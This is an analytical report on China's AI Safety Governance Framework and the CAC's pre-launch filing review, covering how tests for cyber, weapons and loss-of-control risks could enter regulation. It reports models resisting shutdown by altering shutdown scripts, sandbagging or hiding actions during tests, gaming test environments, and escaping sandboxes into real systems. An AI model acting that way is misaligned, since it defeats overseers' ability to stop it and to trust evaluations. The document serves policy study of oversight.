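There is no good evidence that the filing has made models less likely to help with cyberattacks or weapons. GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious requests show that a Chinese developer can build some protection, and MiniMax's results show that strong resistance to jailbreaks is possible. But neither result can be traced to a requirement in the standard, and the review did not prevent other leading Chinese developers from releasing models with much weaker safeguards.

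## What the AI Safety Governance Framework asks about frontier risks

The Basic Requirements don't cover loss of control or help with weapons and cyberattacks. TC260 covers these risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, and has published three versions, each during China's annual cybersecurity week in September. The warnings about AI escaping human control have become more detailed and urgent each year, but the countermeasures have developed more slowly.

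### Authors and status

The CAC, which runs the filing, has guided the work on all three versions of the framework, while TC260 has worked with different partners on each. TC260 led the first version itself, with contributions from across the Chinese AI community, and the national computer emergency response team organised the drafting of the second. TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, along with other research institutes and companies, to help write version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

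AI companies also contributed to the framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis of version 2.0 for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the framework's acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, alongside leading laboratories, universities and technical bodies close to the government.

The Framework has no legal force. DataGuidance's *China*, an overview of version 1.0, says it is neither a mandatory law or regulation nor a national standard. Version 3.0 isn't mandatory either, but regulators may use it as a benchmark for AI products, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The article's source is Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, whom state television interviewed. In the fuller Chinese text of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*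 (2026), he compares the Framework to a ruler that regulators can hold against a company. Wen is an academic, not a CAC official, so he is predicting how officials will behave, but companies that depend on the CAC's approval still have reason to take his prediction seriously.

### Version 1.0: frontier risks with weak countermeasures

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published on 9 September 2024, already named the main frontier risks. TC260 warned that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". It classed these as ethical risks, alongside discrimination and changes to the traditional social order.

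The AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also warned that AI could help people build cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. A separate entry on ordinary cyberattacks covered password cracking, malicious code and phishing emails.

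A table at the end of the document pairs each risk with technical measures. For frontier risks, the pairs often don't fit.

| Risk in version 1.0 | Paired technical measure |
|---|---|
| AI becoming uncontrollable | Emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health |
| Misuse of weapons technology | Limit services to what users need, remove features open to abuse, and trace how customers use the system |
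| Cyberattacks | Protect the model from interference and tampering |
| Flaws passed on when developers reuse a model | Protect the model from tampering, and control its output of sensitive personal information and important data |

The measure against cyberattacks protects the model from attackers but does not stop it from helping them. The measure against loss of control depends on where a system is used, so it would apply to a hospital's diagnostic tool but not to a far more capable model that a laboratory had just finished training. Elsewhere, the framework assigns the duty to keep AI under human control to users in key sectors, such as government departments, and not to developers.

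Two other measures are more relevant. The first is for developers to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. TC260 listed this as a response to data problems, although it relates more directly to misuse. The second is to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold. Unlike the filing, which selects services by their influence on the public, registration would select systems by their power. TC260 didn't give a figure for the threshold or say who would keep the register.

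The AI Safety Governance Framework also says developers should evaluate their models regularly, combine manual and automated tests, use simulated environments known as sandboxes, and write detailed reports with plans for improvement. None of these testing instructions mentions weapons or loss of control by name.

Version 1.0 of the framework said little about open-weight models. It warned that flaws in a foundation model could spread to products built on it, but didn't discuss what criminals might do with downloaded weights. It also recommended open-source release as a way to make the AI supply chain more secure.

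### Version 2.0: more detail on catastrophe

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, TC260 said it updated the framework because AI had progressed "beyond expectation", especially in reasoning models and small, efficient open-source models. In the revised loss-of-control scenario, AI makes a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence and might then gather resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. TC260 also added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.

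An appendix on trustworthy AI made this principle somewhat more specific. People should have a control system at critical stages and make the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator stop a system immediately. These measures address the problem much more directly than the emergency controls in version 1.0, because they apply to the system itself and not only to the sector that uses it.

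According to the entry on weapons, developers train models on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems can also look up documents while they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Terrorists or extremists could use both the trained knowledge and the retrieved documents to acquire know-how. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably involves knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

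One of the framework's countermeasures, excluding sensitive weapons data from training, is unchanged from version 1.0. It addresses only half of the danger TC260 describes, because a model can still retrieve from a website or a user's files a document that was not in its training data.

TC260 warned that defects in an open model could spread and grow as others adapted it, and that open foundation models made it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. They were less impressed by TC260's response, which was to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Such an assessment might find a defect before others copy it, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from retraining a model without defects.

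### The five risk levels

In version 1.0, TC260 had only proposed that someone should grade AI systems. Version 2.0 has an actual scale, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Three factors determine the level:

- the application scenario, meaning what people use the system for;
- the level of intelligence;
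- the scale of use.

A shop's customer service bot would presumably rank low on all three factors, and an agent that helped run a national power grid would rank high. Sheehan and Singer describe the system as still rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expected each sector's regulators to adapt it to their own fields. A health ministry, for example, might define what counts as a major risk in diagnosis.

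The grading scale suits finished products better than frontier models. A general-purpose model has no single scenario, because the same model can write poems or search for software flaws. Before launch it has no users, so its scale of use is zero, although its abilities may already be dangerous. With an open-weight model, the developer may never learn how many people run it or why. Only the level of intelligence describes the model itself, so a regulator grading frontier models would need to weight it much more heavily than the other two factors.

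In version 3.0, TC260 keeps the same three factors in its principles and devotes the first appendix to grading. It now puts more emphasis on matching countermeasures to the grades, a change that the state media outlet CNR also stresses in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Wen describes this as a moving balance, with stricter safety measures where innovation proves riskier and looser ones where it is safer.

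TC260 had started work on a formal standard much earlier. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. The word "applications" in its title suggests this standard, too, will mainly grade products.

### Version 3.0: from a future scenario to reported incidents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, treats loss of control as a problem that has begun to appear. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of self-acceleration, with models learning and optimising by themselves and each improvement helping to produce the next. TC260 calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can predict and control. A year earlier, it had said only that a future leap in intelligence could not be ruled out.

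The principles in Version 1.0 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development. It also calls for active research on consensus rules for catastrophic AI risks, and for systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI under human control at all times. Xi Jinping had used nearly the same words about human control in Shanghai that July, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports, so the principle has support well above TC260.

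#### Models that resist, hide and break out

The most specific passage concerns models that depart from what their developers expect. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In a separate box, TC260 describes three kinds of behaviour from industry reports:

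- Some models continued working after a user told them to shut down, for example by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped its isolation and broke into real systems outside.

TC260 doesn't name any models or companies, but its account of models breaking into real systems during tests closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, according to The Straits Times.

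TC260 concludes from these cases that such behaviour threatens people's ability to control and interrupt a model and makes safety evaluations less valid. A model that hides an ability during a test can pass without being safe. Asking it more questions won't necessarily help, because the model may detect that those are a test too.

#### Cyberattacks without a human attacker

Version 1.0 of the framework described AI as a tool for human hackers. TC260 repeats this concern in version 3.0 and updates it, because an attacker can now direct a complex operation in ordinary language or build an autonomous cyber weapon and pass it on. Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples of malicious code may fail against attacks that adapt.

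The new danger is that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal may break rules, form the intention to attack and carry out the whole operation without anyone asking it to. In severe cases, this could cause widespread incidents without warning. TC260 links the danger to agents that can use networks, run programs and handle files when their behavioural limits, isolation or real-time monitoring are too weak. Developers can at least test and improve those safeguards, so this diagnosis is more practical than the old warning about self-aware AI.

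#### Open and closed models

TC260 criticises both ways of releasing a model. With a closed model, one company designs the safety mechanism, outsiders can hardly audit it and users can't adapt it. With an open model, anyone may remove, weaken or bypass the mechanism, and the developer can't repair every downloaded copy. This describes the misuse problem more precisely than version 2.0 did, because it accounts for safeguards that work perfectly before release but can be removed afterwards.

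Wen's television interviewer said version 3.0 forbids certain acts by people who download and use open models. Such a ban still lets developers publish the weights. Because the framework is non-binding, the ban carries no penalty of its own, and few people could notice a violation on a private computer.

#### Agents

Version 3.0 has a new appendix with a risk management framework for agents. It takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, nearly twice as many as the appendices on grading and trustworthy AI together. In the main text, TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups:

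- stolen identities and excessive permissions;
- errors in planning, including goals that an attacker has hijacked;
- compromised tools and services;
- memories that someone has distorted, poisoned or stolen.

Most of these are security problems that a company would want to solve even if it had no interest in frontier risks, because customers won't trust an agent that leaks passwords or deletes the wrong files. Companies are therefore more likely to adopt the agent measures than to act on warnings about human survival. The CAC and other agencies had also issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. The Straits Times reports that these require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

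#### The response in version 3.0

CNR describes both technical and managerial measures. The technical measures include safety testing, identifying AI-generated content and tracing problems to their source. For the managerial measures, companies should have internal rules and emergency procedures, and build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. TC260 also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new technology under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes.

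Officials from the two drafting bodies gave different accounts of how developed testing is. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre thought that compliance testing still needed improvement, and that there were no regular professional tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of a model's safeguards.

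The problems on Wang's list are fairly familiar. For instance, the Basic Requirements already call for providers to look for backdoors. If there are still no regular professional tests for such problems, reliable tests for deception or resistance to shutdown are probably further away.

### What an examiner could check

The Framework's provisions differ widely in how easily an official could test them. Some are principles with no specified test. Others are duties to follow a process, which an official can check mainly by reading documents. A few cover features that the official could try out before launch.

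| Demand | Version | Kind | Possible check before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | 3.0 | Principle | None until someone defines a test |
| Study consensus rules on catastrophic risks | 3.0 | Principle | None, as no single provider can do this |
| Test models regularly and write detailed reports | 1.0 | Process duty | Read the reports |
| Assess how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models | 2.0 | Process duty | Read the assessment |
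| Have emergency controls in key sectors | 1.0 | Process duty | Read the plan or watch a drill |
| Provide circuit breakers and one-click control | 2.0 | Feature | Use them while the system is working |
| Be able to return to an earlier version | 1.0 | Feature | Ask for a demonstration |
| Keep sensitive weapons data out of training | 1.0 and 2.0 | Feature, in part | Search the data or question the model |

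Even the demands in the last three rows would need more detail before an official could pass or fail a model on them. An examiner could press a stop button and time how long the model takes to stop, but this would show only that the button works when the model doesn't interfere. To test for the behaviour in TC260's box, the examiner would have to give the model a task, let it find the shutdown script and check whether it changed the script. Someone would also have to decide how many trials to run, and whether one act of resistance was enough to fail the model.

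The rule on weapons data is hard to check for a different reason. An examiner can ask a model about nerve agents, but a refusal doesn't prove that the data were absent from training, since the model may refuse questions it is able to answer. Searching the data directly would require a definition of "sensitive". Much of the biology that could help a weapon maker also appears in medical textbooks, and removing all of it would make a model much less useful.

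Unlike the Basic Requirements, version 1.0 of the Framework contains no sample size, pass mark or numerical threshold for any of its measures. This is partly because the Framework is meant to guide later standards, and because nobody has agreed on what share of weapons questions a model may safely answer.

Other Chinese organisations have gone further. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a voluntary framework with detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The framework serves as a template for developers of general-purpose AI. Evaluators can test a model against such thresholds, for example by checking whether it can complete a particular stage of an attack. TC260 could adopt the same approach.

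### How much influence the Framework has

Sheehan and Singer expect the Framework to affect Chinese rules. They compare version 2.0 with the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST, the American standards agency, published in January 2023. Both are voluntary, but Sheehan and Singer argue that China's system is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the American system would.

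Sheehan and Singer point to the standards work that followed version 1.0. Within four months, TC260 published a draft list of the standards that China had or would need to put the Framework into practice. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the time Sheehan and Singer wrote. Work on the grading standard also started quickly after version 2.0.

The labelling standards are weaker evidence than they seem. Chinese rules had required labels on some AI-generated content since 2023, before the Framework existed, so the CAC had its own reasons to want a detailed standard. Labelling is also one of the least controversial demands in the Framework. We can't infer from the regulator's interest in identifying artificial pictures whether it would delay a leading company's model over the information that model can give about pathogens.

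TC260's intended audience also matters, because if the Framework is mainly diplomacy, its warnings about catastrophe may never become domestic rules. The official English translations and references to China's Global AI Governance Initiative suggest a foreign audience. But Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mostly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the United Nations General Assembly met the following week and China presented a different AI initiative there. Version 3.0 also appeared at the domestic event, in Jinan, but its text promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization and an early global framework, so the Framework is evidently meant for both domestic and foreign audiences.

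A harder problem is that frontier risks may not be a priority. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer note that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. They don't expect this to change. They also judge that Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, and that Chinese evaluation of frontier risks lags behind American work. They think the added technical detail in version 2.0 may mean that the government has begun to treat safety as more than a symbol. Version 3.0 gives some support to this cautious conclusion from October 2025, because TC260 now describes specific failures of particular kinds of systems.

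The national version of the Basic Requirements gives more reason for doubt. The authorities issued it in April 2025, seven months after TC260 had warned about loss of control and weapons in version 1.0 of the Framework, but they didn't add either danger to the list of risks or require any test questions on it.

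## How frontier safety tests could enter the filing

In February 2024, TC260 issued TC260-003, a technical document that served as the standard for the filing. It included a warning about frontier risks but didn't require any tests for them. The national standard that replaced it, GB/T 45654-2025, has no such warning. The CAC could still add frontier tests to the review, and its recent treatment of AI companions and agents suggests how it might do so.

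### A warning without a test

The warning is in the general provisions of TC260-003. In CSET's translation, providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. They must be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and they must watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The "shall" is firmer than the "should" TC260 used for the size of the keyword list and the question banks.

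A provider could ignore the warning and still report that it fully met the requirements. The self-assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, but the warning was in chapter 4, and none of the required test questions dealt with it.

The warning disappeared early in the drafting of the national standard. In the May 2024 draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation replaced the general provisions with an overview that names cybersecurity, data security and personal information as key issues for generative AI services. The final text has neither a general provisions chapter nor an overview chapter. The drafters may have wanted only requirements that an assessor could check, and there was no agreed method for measuring self-replication. They may also have preferred to leave frontier risks to the Framework, which TC260 first published about four months after the draft.

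Officials could use a few provisions in the current standard to add frontier safety tests to the filing. These include the backdoor checks and the catch-all entry for illegal content. The State Administration for Market Regulation also requires emergency measures for models and monitoring for adversarial attacks, though assessors verify these two mainly by reading records.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos made the lack of a cyber test a more urgent problem. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported in May that the model was very good at finding software flaws and might be able to turn them quickly into working attacks. Anthropic had let only its own researchers, a few partners and vetted security specialists use it. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July podcast with Matt Sheehan and the technology writer Kevin Xu, the American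 think tank IAPS expected China to have a comparable model by February 2027.

The CAC and its partners could bring frontier tests into the filing in four ways, and each has some precedent.

| Route | Who would act | What would change | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New risks in the standard | TC260, the market regulator and the Standardization Administration | Risk list, question banks and pass marks | Late addition of backdoor checks and on-device rules |
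| New items in the self-assessment report | CAC | Filing form and contents of the report | Report required from human-like services |
| Unpublished instructions to testers | National and provincial CAC offices | Questions and tasks that officials use | Malicious-code safeguards at MiniMax |
| Deeper review for some services | CAC with other ministries | A new rule or a special category in the filing | Rules on human-like services and expert ethics review |

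### New risks in the standard

TC260 could add cyberattacks and weapons to the risk list and require test questions on both. The last revision suggests that it can add new subjects fairly late in the drafting. Rules for models on users' devices and a duty to inspect models for backdoors were missing from the May 2024 draft but were in the final text eleven months later. If a new national standard took too long, TC260 could first publish a technical document in its own name, as it did in 2024.

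Adding questions about severe risks in the existing format would produce a weak test. The 90% pass mark applies to all risks together, so severe risks would need their own pass mark. The question bank would also need harmless questions on the same subjects, such as how to repair a software flaw or how a vaccine works. The standard already requires harmless questions on political subjects.

Even good questions would measure only whether a model will help, not how much it can do. Questions can hardly test for loss of control. If a model answers that it would not resist being shut down, that is weak evidence of how it would behave with access to the shutdown script.

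Standards for agents may be a more promising place for such a test. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In a translation by the China newsletter Sinocism, the agencies call safety and reliability bottom-line requirements. They want a system of standards that covers security and certification, and they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

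The standards bodies followed quickly. On 1 July TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*, 2026). The Standardization Administration's plan for a mandatory standard on agent applications dates from the same month, although the standard may take much longer.

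An agent that ignores a stop command or exceeds its permissions is both a defective product and an early example of lost control. Regulators can therefore require a test for this behaviour without agreeing on whether AI threatens humanity. The CAC could then ask for the results in the filing. But TC260's July guidelines are for organisations that deploy or use agents, and a standard with the same focus could miss dangerous behaviour in the underlying model.

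### New items in the self-assessment report

The CAC could also change what providers have to report without waiting for a new standard. Under TC260-003, the report already had to meet whatever requirements applied at the time of filing, and providers could attach material that didn't fit the format.

In *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher who has written a book on AI in China, expects that the new items would require developers to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities. Developers would also face stricter control of changes after they retrain a model or connect it to new tools. This control matters because a model that is fairly harmless in a chat window may be able to do much more when it can run programs.

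The closest precedent is a set of 2026 rules on human-like interactive services, such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists what a provider's safety report must cover. Besides general items such as the handling of training data and complaints, the list includes items specific to the risks of these services, such as how the provider recognises and responds to users in extreme situations, how long people use the service and how old they are. A similar report for frontier models could cover which tools the model can operate, how difficult a cyberattack it has completed in tests, and what it did when testers tried to stop it.

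Such a report would depend on tests that many Chinese companies don't yet run well. Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that Chinese frontier companies don't test for extreme risks at anywhere near the level or sophistication of American ones, apart from small pockets of work. A reporting duty would give them a reason to start, but also a reason to avoid testing thoroughly, because finding a dangerous ability might delay their launch. To prevent this, the CAC would have to specify the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use, and ask for the full logs as well as a score.

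### Unpublished instructions to testers

Officials don't publish their test questions, so they could add cyber tasks at any time and tell only the companies concerned. Sheehan expects this to happen first. He said the required tests "don't include cyber", but predicted that the CAC would add cyber tests to the existing pre-launch procedure.

He gave one piece of evidence that the CAC has begun to take an interest. During a July 2026 campaign against problems in AI applications, MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code. This is the clearest known case of the CAC acting on a cyber risk in a model. But the demand came from a campaign, not a filing review, and concerned what the model would write on request. It doesn't show that anyone measured how well the model could carry out an attack.

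Private instructions would suit how the CAC deals with large companies. Sheehan said that, at least a year or two earlier, officials had met weekly with the companies' policy staff, sometimes only to exchange views. He thought it would be self-destructive for a company to release a much more powerful model without warning the officials. Xu said that no Chinese company had ever released a model to the public without first giving notice or registering. That may well be true of the leading companies, but it can't be true of every small developer, given how many unfiled services the CAC's campaigns have targeted.

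This route is also flexible. After version 3.0 of the Framework was released, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said testers should adjust the content, range and scenarios of their tests as technology develops, state broadcaster CNR reports. Secrecy even helps in a capability test, because developers can't train a model on tasks they haven't seen. In June 2026, a US presidential order similarly called for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.

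The disadvantage is that nobody outside the process could tell whether the tests existed or were any good. Before applying, a company wouldn't know which safeguards to build, and a provincial office without cyber specialists might run a much easier test than Beijing or Shanghai.

Officials would also have to be willing to stop a launch. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that approvals were essentially licences in 2023 but have since become more like registration. This moves him closer to Zhang's view, although he still describes a burdensome set of tests. A cyber test would change little if no leading company could fail it, so the CAC might have to return to its stricter practice of 2023.

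### A deeper review for some services

The CAC could keep the current review for most filings and examine only the riskiest services more closely. It took a similar approach to human-like services. The 2026 rules cover only those that offer continuing emotional interaction, and exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research.

According to Latham & Watkins, a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial CAC office in any of these cases:

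- It is about to launch such a service or add such a feature to an existing one.
- New technology has changed the service significantly.
- The service has reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- The service may put national security or the public interest at risk.
- The CAC has specified some other circumstance.

The provincial office reviews the reports in writing each year. If a provider hasn't done an assessment, officials can order one and inspect the premises. App stores must check the assessment and filing status before they list such an app. A provider that discovers a major safety risk must act on it, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service. Fines reach 100,000 yuan in serious cases, or 200,000 if a violation has harmed people's lives or health.

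MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026) describes the framework as tiered supervision. A similar rule for frontier models would need different tiers, because the number of users is a poor measure of the danger. Emotional dependence becomes a bigger social problem as more people use a companion, but a model that can break into a power company is dangerous with a single user. The trigger for significant technical changes would suit frontier models better. The five agencies behind the rules would only have to define "significant" by what the model can do.

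The filing list now has categories too. Of the 133 services that completed their filing in September and October 2026, the CAC counted three as on-device services for phones and one as a human-like interactive service. It had announced the three phone services, including YOYO Claw, separately on 23 September, according to Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026).

Both categories have written requirements, with a section of the Basic Requirements covering models that run on devices and separate rules covering human-like services. But the CAC hasn't disclosed whether officials tested these four services differently from the others. The categories show that the CAC can sort services within the filing, as it would have to do for frontier models, but they don't yet show that it examines some more closely.

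China also has a form of expert review for high-risk AI, in ethics measures from March 2026. Han Kun (2026) explains that outside experts must re-examine three kinds of activity after an organisation's own ethics committee has reviewed them:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's emotions, life or health;
- algorithms that can guide public consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety is at stake.

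The last class is the nearest thing in Chinese rules to a special review for loss of control. However, an organisation can skip the expert review if it has already completed a filing that included an ethics review. For frontier models, regulators would have to do the opposite and require an expert review when a filing contained certain answers.

### What the tests would need

All four routes would change the paperwork or the powers behind the review, but none would create a working test. An official can run a content test with an account, a list of questions and staff who recognise a forbidden answer. Tests for frontier risks are harder in almost every respect.

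| | Content test | Cyber test | Loss-of-control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question | Use tools to attack a copy of a real network | Complete a job while someone tries to limit or stop the model |
| Examiner | Trained reader | Security specialist | Specialist in model behaviour |
| Setting | Ordinary test account | Isolated computers | Isolated computers that don't look like a test |
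| Measure | Share of acceptable answers | Hardest attack the model can complete | How often and how seriously it disobeys |
| Possible response to failure | Retrain and test again | Add safeguards, limit access or delay launch | Delay launch until the developer understands the cause |

The CAC already has paired test accounts. Examiners could use the unfiltered ones to measure what a model can do and the filtered ones to check how well the public product prevents misuse. According to Sheehan, companies have not historically had to hand over the model's weights. Access through an interface is probably enough for a first cyber test if it lets the model use tools for hours at a time.

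Tests can miss a model's hidden abilities. A model trained to refuse malicious requests may appear less capable than it is, and someone who later gets around the refusals can use its full ability. American and British testers often reduce this problem by asking developers to switch off safeguards. If a model deliberately performs badly, examiners might have to retrain a copy or study its internal workings, either of which would require the weights or close cooperation from the developer.

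Cyber tests also need repeated attempts. Kimi K3, for instance, completed its simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, an examiner who gives it three attempts has a 73% chance of seeing none succeed (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The examiner would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and about 300 to catch a model that resists shutdown in 1% of cases with the same probability. Each attempt at a network attack may take hours and require a fresh copy of the test network, so a provincial office couldn't run such a test on its own equipment for every applicant.

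The test facilities must be secure, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An examiner who gives a powerful model hacking tools in a faulty sandbox could cause the accident the test is meant to prevent.

Setting a threshold is partly a political decision. The ability to find software flaws helps companies repair them as much as it helps criminals exploit them, so a rule against any such ability would ban useful programming tools. A more sensible threshold would depend on what a model can do without expert help, for example whether it can take over a well-defended network from start to finish. The thresholds from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI are a possible starting point.

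The rule for handling failed tests may differ most from current practice. When a model fails a content test now, its provider adjusts it and tries again. The same approach works for a model that too readily writes malware, but it could be harmful for one that deceives its examiners. Repeated training against a known test may teach the model to recognise the test and behave well only during it. After a failure of this kind, officials would need an explanation of the cause and a new test that the developer hasn't seen.

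### Who could run them

Sheehan sees no Chinese equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has spent years building expertise in frontier risks. Several Chinese organisations have some of what such a body would need. The national computer emergency response team has expertise in cyberattacks, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models against thresholds for severe risks. Both are listed as drafters of TC260-003, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for cybersecurity review and certification. The CAC could ask one of these organisations to test the few most capable models and leave ordinary filings to the provinces.

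Private evaluators could do some of the work. TC260-003 allowed providers to hire an outside agency for their self-assessment, and the current standard lists third-party evaluation institutions among its intended users. But an evaluator that a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the results would be more reliable if the CAC selected the evaluator and received its report directly.

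On 13 July 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to develop the ministry's own safety benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will combine automated stress tests with human supervision, partly to reduce false answers, data leaks and jailbreaks.

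The benchmark will include 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the Basic Requirements. The same research centre helped draft the national standard, so the benchmark will probably use that list or something close to it. If so, it would improve measurement of risks the filing already covers but wouldn't add loss of control or the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its work on jailbreaks would still be useful, because a safeguard against malware has little value if users can easily get around it.

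The security services have plenty of people who understand cyberattacks, but they would have a conflict of interest. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might prefer to keep the flaws a model finds rather than have them fixed. Sheehan mentioned an extreme outcome in which the security services take over the most powerful models. He thought this unlikely and unwise, because they couldn't train models as well as the companies do.

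Foreign evaluators are an unlikely choice for now. A participant in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts reported in the Geopolitechs article that the Americans had proposed cooperation on testing and assessments of biological risks. Some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations would become a way to spy on Chinese companies, and would probably consider inspection of a model's weights or code unacceptable. Sheehan made the more modest suggestion that American experts could explain how to run such tests, without seeing any Chinese model or sharing anything that makes models more capable.

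### How China might respond to its own Mythos

Hogue-Spears has the most optimistic view of the existing system. The US government had to improvise in June 2026. It first introduced a voluntary scheme for early government access, then imposed export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline for days or weeks, and finally asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. He argues that China already has a published procedure in which a company submits evidence before launch, and that extending it from content to capabilities "requires no new legal theory", only standards for what triggers a review and which evidence a developer must file.

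He is largely right about the administration. The CAC knows the companies, has access to their models before launch and can withhold a filing number. Its legal basis for doing so is weak, but that hasn't stopped it so far. But most of the additions he lists concern disclosure, control of changes and conditions on access. Creating the missing examiners, facilities and thresholds would take longer than adding a section to a form, and without them officials would have to rely on what the developer told them.

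Sheehan also thinks China is better prepared than the United States was, because everyone knows which agency is in charge. He expects modest cyber tests at first. If a Chinese model suddenly reached the level of Mythos, he would expect a staged release. Government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure would get the model first to repair their systems, followed by selected companies and then the public. Sheehan stressed that a staged release would be a significant change from current Chinese practice. Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organisations early access to Mythos.

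Xu expects less disruption because a model that finds flaws can also help to repair them. He, too, foresees a delay while banks and public infrastructure fix their software, but he thinks a government agency would choose who gets early access, whereas Anthropic made that choice for Glasswing. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, doubts that a short delay would be enough, because officials might never feel ready to approve a full release if new dangers kept appearing. For a model that fails the tests, Xu's view favours a fixed waiting period, while Schneider's favours a restriction without an end date.

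In ChinaTalk's July 2026 article *China's Mythos Moment*, which shares its title with the podcast, staff gave widely different odds for an ordinary release, a staged release and a model that the state keeps for itself. Schneider put 65% on a staged release. One colleague gave the ordinary and staged releases 45% each, partly because Kimi K3 had just come out without apparent close scrutiny. Irene Zhang thought the state would most likely keep the model for itself, at 45%.

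The article illustrates each outcome with a fictional story. In one, the CAC changes its registry rules in September 2026 to require companies to report every major update and assess themselves for catastrophic cyber risks. The CAC's real notice of 20 November contains no such change. The notice still directs services with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization to the filing or the registration, and doesn't mention cyber capabilities.

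## Models and uses that the launch review does not reach

Frontier tests in the filing would apply only to models that are filed. Article 17 covers services offered to the public in mainland China, but a model can escape from a test environment, help a foreign hacker or lose its safeguards without being offered as such a service. Other rules, company policies and private contact with officials cover parts of this gap.

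| Case | What the rules cover | What practice adds | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used only inside its developer | Exempt from the Interim Measures | Talks with officials, ethics review of some research | Escape or theft during development |
| Sold only to businesses | Exempt if the public can't use it | Officials may interpret "the public" broadly | Failure of an agent in a sensitive system |
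| Offered only abroad | Exempt | Little that outsiders can see | Misuse by foreign customers |
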